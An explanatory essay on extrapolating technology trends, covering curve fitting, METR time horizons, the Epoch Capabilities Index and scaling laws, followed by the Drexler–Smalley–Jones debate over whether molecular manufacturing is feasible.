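# Molecular manufacturing, chip scaling and the extrapolation of AI capability trends

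## How trend lines are extended, and what can stop them

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. People have applied it to aircraft speeds, solar power and the number of transistors on a chip, and forecasts of artificial intelligence now rely heavily on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, lists it alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models that project the growth of computing power.

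Extending a trend line requires no theory of why the quantity has grown, so the method is useful where no good theory exists. But the forecasts people care about most tend to reach into conditions where nobody has measured anything yet, such as chips with parts a few atoms wide or AI models trained with a hundred times more computing power than any so far. Forecasters therefore need to know when a line fitted to past measurements will still hold under those conditions.

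### Exponential and logistic curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its value after time t is x0 exp(rt), where x0 is the starting value and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. Suppose a machine handles 100 items an hour and that number doubles every two years. After ten years (five doublings) it handles 3,200, and after twenty years 102,400. If the true doubling time is eighteen months, the twenty-year figure is about a million, so a six-month error in the doubling time changes the forecast by about a factor of ten. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth appears as a straight line, which can be extended with a ruler.

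Nothing real grows like this for ever. The simplest curve that starts the same way and then flattens is the logistic curve, also called a sigmoid or S-curve:

K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling. The midpoint t0 is when the quantity reaches half of K and is growing fastest, and r sets how steep the climb is. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than the 1 beside it that the formula is approximately K exp(r(t − t0)), which is exponential growth. Long after t0, that term is close to zero and the value is close to K.

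The early part of the curve therefore contains almost no information about the ceiling. If K doubles and t0 moves later by one doubling time, the early curve stays almost the same. The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
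| 15 | 970 | 24,681 | 32,768 |

A forecaster in year 5 whose measurements are accurate to within ten percent can't tell these apart. Anyone fitting curves to AI data faces the same problem. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do, says it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its own results partly because small differences in the data would yield wildly different ceilings (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A statistical reanalysis of the same results, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tries four reasonable curves and finds that they fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

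The common retort that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid is true, but it doesn't help predict when. Astral Codex Ten's essay on that retort, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, recommends working out the process behind the trend where possible, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. When the process is unknown, the essay uses Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, the law gives a trend that is T years old a chance of T/(T + s) of surviving at least s more years. A seven-year-old trend then has a 22 percent chance of ending within two years, which is the essay's figure for AI if one counts from 2019. The choice of start date is subjective, as the essay more or less concedes, and it changes the probability.

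### Regimes, envelope curves and barriers

A steady trend on a chart is driven by some mechanism that works only within limits. A regime is the range of conditions in which one mechanism drives an improvement. Propeller aircraft got faster as designers gave them more powerful engines and more streamlined shapes, and within that regime past gains were a fair guide to future ones. Propellers lose efficiency near the speed of sound, so going much faster took jet engines. This was a regime change, a move to conditions where a different mechanism drives the improvement.

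The airspeed record continued on trend through that change. Astral Codex Ten describes it as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved, approached its limits and gave way to a better one. Each generation follows an S-curve, and the overall trend they trace together is the envelope curve. An envelope can climb smoothly for decades while every technology under it levels off. Two people can therefore read the same chart correctly and still disagree, because one points to the flattening of the present technology and the other to the unbroken envelope. The person who extends the envelope is assuming, often without saying so, that a successor will arrive in time.

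Three kinds of barrier can stop or slow a trend. The first is a law of nature, such as the rule that no signal can cross a chip faster than light. The second is an unsolved engineering problem. Fusion powers the Sun, so physics allows it, but nobody has built a fusion plant that sells electricity. The third is a cost that nobody will pay. The United States had working rockets when it stopped sending astronauts to the Moon in 1972, but it was no longer willing to pay for the missions.

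The distinction between physical limits, engineering problems and cost barriers matters because each is overcome differently. Money can't change a law of nature, but a different design may get around the limit it sets. Chip designers, for example, can put parts closer together so that signals have less far to travel. A good idea may solve an engineering problem, but its timing is hard to predict. Whether a cost barrier holds depends on prices and on how badly somebody wants the result. These categories overlap in practice, since an engineering problem that would take fifty years and a trillion dollars to solve looks like a cost barrier to whoever holds the budget.

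### Two kinds of forecast

Forecasters can extend a measured series, or they can argue from physical law that a device nobody has built could exist. Extending a series gives rates and dates but does not establish that the mechanism behind the trend will last. An argument from physics can show that a device is possible, and perhaps estimate its performance, but it cannot give a date. It goes wrong if the calculation leaves something out or if there is no affordable way to develop the device. People who argue from physics often rely on an existence proof, a working natural example that shows a kind of system is possible, such as birds for flying machines or the human brain for artificial intelligence.

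Moore's law, the best-known measured trend in technology, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. The chip engineer Gordon Moore first made this observation in 1965. In its usual form, the number doubles about every two years, which is about a thirty-two-fold increase in a decade. Despite its name, Moore's law is a record of what an industry achieved, not a law of nature. The quantity it tracks is easy to define because transistors are physical objects that can be counted.

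Molecular manufacturing is a forecast of the other sort. In 1981 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build products by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine presses a reactive molecule against a chosen site until a chemical bond forms there. Chemists, by contrast, ordinarily let molecules drift in a liquid until they meet. A proposed molecular machine that builds in this way is called an assembler, and later designs put many assemblers into a fixed factory, called a nanofactory. Proponents usually cite the ribosome, the machine in living cells that assembles proteins from genetic instructions, as proof that such machines can exist, but how much it proves about assemblers has long been disputed.

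### How the time horizon is computed

AI progress has no unit as easy to count as transistors, so one approach is to measure it by how long tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure for METR with 170 tasks, a suite that later grew to 228. The short tasks include picking out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. The long ones include speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips, which takes eight hours.

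Skilled professionals first attempt the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. This does not always work out. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 29 percent of the 228 tasks as having no usable timings, so that an expert's estimate has to stand in. Each AI model then tries each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model the researchers fit

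p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon, while β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of one hour and, using logarithms to base 2, a β of 0.6. It succeeds on about 23 percent of four-hour tasks and on 80 percent of twelve-minute tasks. That fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is about what Kwa and colleagues found in real models. (The S-curve here runs along task length. It implies no ceiling on progress over time.)

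The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the horizons are calculated without release dates, so the exponential pattern comes from the data, not the method.

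A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model works alone; models usually finish such tasks much faster. A horizon measured on one kind of work also does not carry over to others. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models must operate a computer by looking at the screen. In the same note, METR estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

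The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single point on it, because a task suite that is too easy raises every model's results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. Equal ratios between horizons also may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models, which makes the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

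A suite also becomes less useful as models pass nearly all its tasks. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that its results have become more sensitive to those choices, and that one correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. By May 2026 METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Its newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

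### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is computed

The other measure starts from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Early models all score near zero on it, later ones all score near the top, and at either end it can't separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, stitches many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

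score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer adjusts all the values together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and the index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if each shares a benchmark with a third model.

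The units are arbitrary, since one can shift or stretch the whole scale without changing any predicted score. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. It rests on the large assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't do so cleanly and make the assumption for simplicity. For example, several Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

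When the index launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. The 20 points between the two anchor models would then be four doublings, or a factor of sixteen. A steady climb on the index therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon, so whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends on which measure is plotted. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling growth exponential, or saying that it has hit a wall, requires a scale on which each added unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. Lewis finds no measure of AI capability with this property. Epoch AI is more hopeful about its own index, and holds that in theory ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

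### Scaling laws

Both of these measures plot results against the calendar. A scaling law relates them to what goes in: it is a fitted relation between a model's error and the computing power, data and parameters used to train it (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model). A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text (not the D in the index). The other letters are constants that researchers fit to many training runs. When a is 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters halves the middle term. E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become.

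Turning such a curve into a dated forecast of what AI will be able to do takes two further steps. Forecasters have to project how fast developers will add chips, electricity and text, and then connect error at predicting text with success at useful tasks, which the formula doesn't cover. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that carry real predictive signal, because the laws have been regular so far. According to Astral Codex Ten, it remains entirely opaque why they hold at all and whether they might at some point stop.

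## The argument that physics permits molecular manufacturing

Drexler argued for more than twenty years that nothing in known physics rules out molecular manufacturing, though his designs changed a good deal in that time. He set out the case in 1981 in a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and presented it to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The technical version is *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his 1991 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. In 2003 he defended the idea in letters to Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who thought the proposed machines were impossible.

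### From proteins to harder machines

The argument starts from the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in cells. By 1981, biologists could already make bacteria produce a new protein by supplying the gene for it. Drexler (1981) pointed out in *Molecular engineering* that anyone who learned to design proteins could therefore use ribosomes to make parts to atomic specifications. The parts would also assemble themselves, as the ribosome does. More than fifty protein molecules drift in solution until their matching surfaces stick together to form a ribosome, and this works in a test tube as well as in a cell.

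Cells also contain counterparts to most of the equipment in a small machine shop. Drexler listed stiff tubes that could serve as struts, the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail, enzymes that hold and alter molecules as clamps and tools do, and single chemical bonds that turn like bearings. He concluded that because such parts work in nature, people could build powered machinery on the same scale.

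The obvious obstacle in 1981 was that nobody could predict how a given protein chain would fold. Drexler replied that engineers didn't need to predict the fold of every protein. Evolution selects proteins that fold reliably, whether or not chemists can predict the result, but a designer can choose sequences whose folds are easy to predict. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, 10^600 would remain. In a 1988 note on the paper, Drexler cited alpha-4, a protein that chemists had designed from scratch, with a stability of 22 kilocalories per mole, against 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar size. Predicting natural folds was still an unsolved problem, so he had been right that design could come first.

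Proteins need water and mild temperatures, though. Drexler's plan therefore has protein machines build a second generation of machines out of compact solids, with strong bonds running in all three dimensions as in diamond. The second generation could work in a vacuum, at high or low temperatures, and with molecules too reactive to survive in water.

At this step the ribosome is no longer much help as an existence proof. It shows that a programmed machine can join molecules in a set order, but it does so in water, and no organism contains a dry machine made of anything like diamond. Drexler answers that evolution produces only what it can reach in small steps, which is why animals have bone rather than graphite composite, and nerves rather than wires. That is a fair reason not to count the absence of such machines in nature against him, but it isn't evidence that they are possible.

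Drexler wrote that a doubter would have to maintain that protein design will stay infeasible, that proteins cannot make up complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build a second generation of machines. Protein design has since proved feasible, and the second position looks weak because cells contain complex protein machines. Drexler answered the third by analogy with organic chemistry, arguing that chemists already make a wide range of structures and that a machine would give them more control. Smalley's main objection, that this chemistry needs something like an enzyme in a liquid, concerns the same step.

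### Position in place of solvent and chance

Drexler's 1981 paper describes machines that position reactive groups, and in 2003 he insisted that he had never meant anything else. Because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to each other, such a machine only has to hold the molecule. Critics often pictured an assembler as a hand with tiny fingers picking up atoms, and Drexler's 1986 description did little to discourage them. It said that assemblers would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", a phrase quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*.

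*Chemical and Engineering News* printed the letters with an introduction by Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, and a diagram of one such operation. In the diagram, a tool carries a carbon-bearing molecule reactive enough to insert itself into a strained double bond at the chosen site without meeting an energy barrier. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds to the carbon, and pulls back to break the other, leaving the carbon in place.

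In ordinary chemistry, the liquid brings molecules together, and its heat supplies the energy for a reaction. Its constant jostling turns the molecules until some of them happen to face the right way. The liquid also surrounds the reacting molecules and can make a reaction easier. Drexler proposes a mechanical substitute for each of these functions. Conveyors would bring the molecules together, applied force could supply energy, and the tool would fix the orientation. Chemical groups built into the tool beside the reacting molecule would replace the surrounding liquid.

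By controlling position, the machine can also target one of many chemically identical sites. A reagent in a flask will react at any of a hundred equivalent sites on a large molecule. A machine brings the reagent to one site and keeps it away from the others, which also prevents most unwanted reactions. It can hold the two molecules together for as long as the reaction needs. Molecules vibrate more than a trillion times a second, so if a machine completes a million steps a second, each step allows about a million well-aimed collisions.

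Heat also shakes the machine itself. A tip held with stiffness s typically wobbles by

√(kT/s)

where kT is the thermal energy, about 4.1 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. With an illustrative stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the wobble is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Larger excursions happen, but the odds fall steeply. Relative to being on target, the likelihood of finding the tip a distance d away is exp(−sd²/2kT). For a miss of 0.15 nanometres, roughly one bond length, that comes to between one and two in a trillion. At half the stiffness it is about one in a million.

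So an assembler has to be stiff, and Drexler became more cautious about the early steps. In 1981 he argued that thermal vibrations in typical structures were small enough for molecular tools to work with atomic precision. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015) describes a first machine that is softer than the hard, dry ones that come later. It is a kind of molecular 3D printer that works in solution, accurate to about a nanometre and too soft to position small molecules exactly. It would uncover chosen sites on a surface and let building blocks drift in from the liquid.

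### Why small machines would be fast

In his second letter to Smalley, Drexler wrote that shrinking moving parts a million-fold makes them operate a million times as often. The speed at which a part can safely move depends mainly on the strength and density of its material, which do not change with size, so a smaller part can move just as fast and has less distance to cover. An arm that moves at speed v over a distance L can make about v/L movements a second. At 10 centimetres a second, a one-metre stroke takes ten seconds and a one-micrometre stroke takes ten millionths of a second.

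Output per kilogram rises by the same factor, because a smaller machine handles proportionally smaller parts. A factory that takes a year to produce its own weight in goods would take 32 seconds if it ran a million times faster.

In the 2015 interview, Drexler applies this to a nanofactory. If molecules spaced one nanometre apart travel at 10 centimetres a second, 100 million pass a given point every second, and a device there could carry out that many reactions. He then cuts the figure to one million to allow for the long chains of devices and the larger machinery that a real factory would need. At that rate, he estimates, a metre-scale nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds.

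The arithmetic is consistent with his older figures. In 1,000 seconds each device would perform a billion reactions. A cube a tenth of a micrometre on a side, about the size of one of the larger devices, contains some 100 million atoms by the estimate in the 1981 paper. If each reaction adds one atom, the device processes ten times as many atoms as it contains, which leaves plenty for conveyors, frames and casing.

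Drexler's estimate also assumes adequate power and cooling, which is harder to accept. He expects energy use per kilogram to be on the same scale as for smelting metal from ore. Aluminium smelters use about 50 megajoules of electricity per kilogram. At that level of energy use, a 100-kilogram nanofactory that built its own weight in 1,000 seconds would draw 5 megawatts, enough for a few thousand homes, and much of it would end up as heat inside a machine the size of a wardrobe. Taking three hours instead would reduce the draw to less than half a megawatt. How fast the factory can get rid of heat may well matter more than how fast its parts move.

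### From small parts to large

The assembler Drexler described in 1986 was a free-standing device that could copy itself, but he had dropped it by 1992. In a letter that opens the book's anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) calls the earlier approach needlessly complex and inefficient, and says tiny self-replicating machines are unnecessary. His later design is a desktop factory with computers, conveyors and fixed positioning devices. As he told Smalley, it has no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming robots.

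Each small device in the factory repeats one job on one kind of molecule. The factory can make many products because it contains many kinds of device. Its feedstock is simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.

The factory turns molecules into objects large enough to hold by working in stages. The smallest machines bond molecules into blocks, somewhat larger ones join blocks into components, and so on. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this convergent assembly and quote Drexler's example of a car. Robots build the car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots build each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and continuing down to molecules takes ten levels. Ten levels of a thousand allow for 10^30 pieces. A one-tonne car has about 10^28 atoms, so nine levels, which allow for only 10^27 pieces, would be too few.

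The big machines at the top move more slowly than the small ones below, but a layer of them can pass on as much material as the layer feeding it. A machine ten times larger takes ten times as long to make a movement, but the piece it moves is a thousand times heavier, so it handles a hundred times as much material per second. It also takes up a hundred times as much floor, so the amount of material handled per unit of floor area stays the same.

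### How well the machines are supposed to work

The performance figures come from several texts and don't all describe the same machine. Drexler gave the plainest summary of the *Nanosystems* figures in the 2003 exchange. He wrote that, for suitably chosen molecules, the book's analysis supports reaction steps at megahertz rates (a million or more per second) with the reliability of digital switching in a computer.

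| Text | Machine | Speed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Engines of Creation* (1986), quoted by Freitas and Merkle | Self-copying assembler of a billion atoms | 1 million atoms per second | A copy of itself in 1,000 seconds |
| Drexler's 2003 summary of *Nanosystems*, in Baum | Device in a nanofactory | Megahertz reaction steps | Not stated |
| 2006 letter, Drexler | 10-kilogram nanofactory | Not stated | 10 kilograms of products in hours or less |
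| 2015 interview, Open Philanthropy | Metre-scale nanofactory | 100 million reactions per second per device, cut to 1 million | Parts for a second factory in about 1,000 seconds |

The figures of a million steps a second and a thousand seconds to make a copy appear again nearly thirty years later, for a completely different design. No laboratory result had raised or lowered them, because no laboratory had a machine to measure.

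Reliability matters as much as speed. If each step fails with probability p, a part made in N steps has a probability of about exp(−pN) of being flawless. For a part made in a billion steps, that probability is effectively zero at an error rate of one in a million, 37 percent at one in a billion, and 99 percent at one in 100 billion. The 1981 paper cites the last rate for DNA copying in some cells. Cells achieve it by checking for errors, and Drexler argued that machines could do the same. The final error rate is roughly the raw rate multiplied by the share of faults that inspection misses. If one step in a million goes wrong and inspection misses one fault in a thousand, one fault in a billion steps gets through. A factory can also throw away bad parts and build in spares.

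The DNA figure shows that molecular machinery can be that accurate, but it was measured in water, on four kinds of building block that evolution had a very long time to work with. For a dry machine laying down carbon, the digital-switching standard has only been calculated, and it applies only to reactions that behave as the calculation assumes.

### What the method can establish

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering and describes it as studying "the timeless implications of known physical law" (quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias). The engineer takes the physics as given, designs a device that present tools can't make, and calculates whether it would work. The design needn't be the best one, and generous safety margins help, since the aim is only to show that something at least this good is possible.

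His model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who showed on paper that rockets could leave the Earth. Tsiolkovsky published his analysis in 1903, and the first satellite flew fifty-four years later, in 1957. Tsiolkovsky's equations were right, but they could not be used to predict how long that would take.

A sound calculation of this kind gives a lower bound on what technology could eventually do, provided the calculation omits nothing important. Drexler presents the National Research Council's 2006 review of his work as a milestone, the first time a competent committee had examined the science. According to his letter, the committee found that error rates, speeds and efficiencies can be calculated in theory "but not predicted with confidence". That falls short of an endorsement, since the committee took the calculations seriously but declined to say that a real machine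 would match them.

The method also does not show how to get from present tools to the device, a gap acknowledged in the 2015 notes. Soft molecular machines in solution are fairly simple to make but difficult to design. Nobody can yet make the hard machines of *Nanosystems*, though they are simple to design. Drexler thought engineers could make the transition gradually, by bringing mechanical transport into a liquid and then using less and less of the liquid, but he had not written much about how. The calculations are therefore strongest for the final device and weakest for the intermediate steps, which would take the money and time.

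### Where the dates came from

The 1981 paper gives no date for molecular manufacturing and warns that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort required. Drexler gave dates later, mostly because people kept asking. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him what to expect by 2010 if the field received the kind of support biotechnology had. Drexler said he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would solve a series of problems. He then gave his usual answer, that fifteen years (until 2007) would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications.

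The dates in *Engines of Creation* are looser than the promise of assemblers within thirty years, or by 2016, that commentators often attribute to it. In one passage Drexler imagines a reader who is thirty in 1986 and suggests that the medicine of 2010, 2020 and 2030 would probably keep that reader alive into the 2040s and 2050s, with the beginnings of cell repair perhaps adding decades. This forecast is about medicine and sets no deadline for an assembler. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book for *Technology Review*, took Drexler's estimate to be under fifty years, or by 2036.

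Drexler did worse in 1995, when seven members of the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists, gave their best estimates for such things as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. The post *a double feature on the extropians* introduces a retrospective on their answers and names him as one of the seven. One commenter's summary of the results ranks him last. According to that summary, he expected the world of 2026 to have full assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. None of these things exists, so if the second-hand summary is roughly right, the forecast failed badly. He was more careful in 2015, when he told Open Philanthropy that he didn't expect nanofactories within ten years, though a well-organised effort might manage it, and none was built in that time.

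None of these dates came from extending a trend in assemblers. Gordon Moore had several years of working chips to plot when he drew his trend line in 1965. Drexler had measurements of enzymes, DNA copying and, later, designed proteins, but no assembler had been built, so he had no improvements in speed, error rate or cost from which to calculate a doubling time.

In a 2006 letter, Drexler came close to applying the growth rate of chips to molecular manufacturing. He wrote that computing power had grown 10,000-fold since *Engines of Creation*, which works out at a doubling every eighteen months, and that DNA technology and microelectronics had each improved some of their basic capabilities more than a billion-fold in fifty years. The developments leading to molecular manufacturing, he wrote, "are of a similar sort and will share this dynamism". The physics in *Nanosystems* provides no evidence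 for that prediction. Chips and DNA sequencing improved through products that people bought at every stage, and each generation helped pay for the next. It was still unclear whether molecular manufacturing would have such products along the way, and using a growth rate taken from chips assumes that it would.

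## The argument that machines cannot simply be shrunk to molecules

Richard Smalley argued in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001) that nanometre-scale robots of the kind Drexler described would never appear. Smalley taught at Rice University and had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon. He supported nanotechnology, campaigned for a national research programme in it, and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started him in the field. Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, physicists at British universities, later made narrower objections that proved harder to answer.

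### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley argued that the strength of a chemical bond depends on all the nearby atoms, not only the two it joins. A machine arm that inserts one atom would therefore also have to control the neighbouring atoms, and each of those would need its own arm. Because the arms are also made of atoms, they would be too thick to fit together in the space available, which is about a nanometre across. In the extracts that Finney (2001) copied to a mailing list, Smalley calls this the fat fingers problem. His sticky fingers problem is that the arm's atoms would bond to the atom they carry, so the arm often couldn't release it in the right place. He considered both problems fundamental.

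Smalley had earlier made the point geometrically, in a passage preserved in another mailing-list post, *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*. Each atom near the reaction site has three coordinates, so a reaction follows a path through a space of roughly 10 to 30 dimensions. An arm that pushes in one or two directions leaves the others uncontrolled. But he said the machine would have to control every nearby atom only if it were to be "completely universal". A machine that carried out only a few reactions might need less control.

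Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who did much of the detailed work on Drexler's scheme, answered both points in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so a single tip can bring one to the other on a surface. Experimenters had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very sharp needle about an atom's distance above a surface. If small molecules were still awkward to handle, ordinary chemistry could supply parts of 10 to 100 atoms, and the machine would only have to join them. Some reactions will fail because the tool sticks, but not necessarily all, and the ribosome has neither problem.

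The 2001 argument, as Smalley stated it, must be wrong because it would also rule out the ribosome. Drexler's further claim, in the 2003 letters that Baum introduced, that the fingers were a straw man that appeared in no proposal is less convincing. Moriarty, in comments on *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* on Soft Machines, Jones's blog, pointed out that *Engines of Creation* has a section on "universal assemblers" that would place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement. Drexler replied that the phrase distorted the 1986 proposal and had even less to do with his ideas since 1992. Smalley was attacking an earlier version of the idea, which the public had read and Drexler had since narrowed.

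### Chemistry without a liquid

In 2003 Smalley set aside his argument about fingers and asked what an assembler would use instead. He agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they can't build anything that is unstable in water, and living things don't make steel, aluminium or silicon crystals. He argued that a machine that worked without water would depend on a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". He also asked how the machine would detect errors and enzymes that needed replacing.

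Drexler replied that his factory had no enzymes to replace, and that systems engineering had familiar remedies for errors and broken parts, such as spare capacity. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, some of them by chemical vapour deposition, in which a gas reacts to leave a solid film on a surface. That process needs neither enzymes nor a liquid. A machine would also control where each reaction happens, and if a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose another target.

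Smalley focused on the last of these points. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but most of the time not the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reliable reactions would amount to more than "a very, very short list". To guide molecules down the right path, he argued, a tool needs a fairly large group of atoms, arranged in three dimensions, that activates the molecules and brings them together. Such a tool would be very much like an enzyme, and Smalley said it would have to work in a liquid.

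The exchange ended there, and both men had left some of the other's best points unanswered. Smalley's only reason for saying that an enzyme-like tool must be wet was that known enzymes are, and even that has exceptions. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) mentions one, the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which does not operate in a watery environment. Smalley also did not respond to the example of vapour deposition, or to Drexler's suggestion that chemical groups built into the tool could do what the liquid does.

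Drexler never said how many reactions were on the list, and the illustration printed with the letters showed one candidate. He inferred that the list was long from the variety of ordinary chemistry. But molecules in a flask meet at every possible angle, and a chemist can throw away whatever comes out wrong. An assembler has to make the right product in the right place almost every time, because the next step depends on it.

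A short list of reactions might be enough if it contained the right ones. The ribosome makes essentially one kind of bond, between twenty kinds of amino acid, and the results include most of the machinery of life. Freitas and Merkle moved in this direction. Their running list of unsolved problems, the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, calls for a "minimal toolset" of just enough tools and reactions to build simple diamond structures. This claim is far more modest than the one in *Engines of Creation*, and general arguments about chemistry weaken it much less.

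### Why cells work the way they do

Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, accepted that cells are full of working molecular machines, but disputed that engineers could therefore shrink the machines they already knew. In *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle* on Soft Machines, he argued that Brownian motion, viscosity and surface forces dominate in the warm, wet environment inside the body, and that intuitions from mechanical engineering fail there.

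Brownian motion is the constant jostling that small objects receive from the molecules around them. Viscosity is a liquid's resistance to flow, and the Reynolds number tells how much it matters:

ρvL/η

Here ρ is the liquid's density, η its viscosity, v the speed of an object moving through it and L the object's size. A high Reynolds number means that momentum outweighs drag. The number is about a million for a person swimming in a pool and about 0.00001 for a device one micrometre long moving at ten micrometres a second. If the device's motor cuts out, it coasts for less than the width of an atom. Surface forces also matter more as parts get smaller. A part shrunk a thousandfold has a thousand times as much surface relative to its volume, so parts that touch tend to stick.

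Cells exploit these conditions. Their components drift until they meet, bind where their shapes match, and change shape when something binds to them. Biological motors depend on thermal jostling to run. Jones calls engineering on these principles soft nanotechnology, and he expected more from it than from miniature gears.

Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that motors made of diamond-like material don't need thermal noise and that a medical robot's gears would sit in sealed housings. They also said such a robot would not resemble a rubber clock bouncing inside a clothes dryer. Jones answered that noise is likely to be very harmful to a rigid motor and that nowhere in the body is quiet enough for one.

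Part of this disagreement concerns only machines that work inside the body. A dry nanofactory contains no liquid, so viscosity would not affect it. Heat and surface forces still would, and much of what Jones asked next was about them.

### Jones's six challenges

In 2006 Jones turned his doubts into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* on Soft Machines. In the comments he compared the post to a referee's report on a $50 million proposal, and said he would recommend rejecting it, awarding $2 million for preliminary studies and asking the applicants to come back in two years. Freitas and Merkle added his points to their own list, in places almost word for word. In 2008 they described the problems he raised as "research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones replied that this was a matter of opinion until the show had started.

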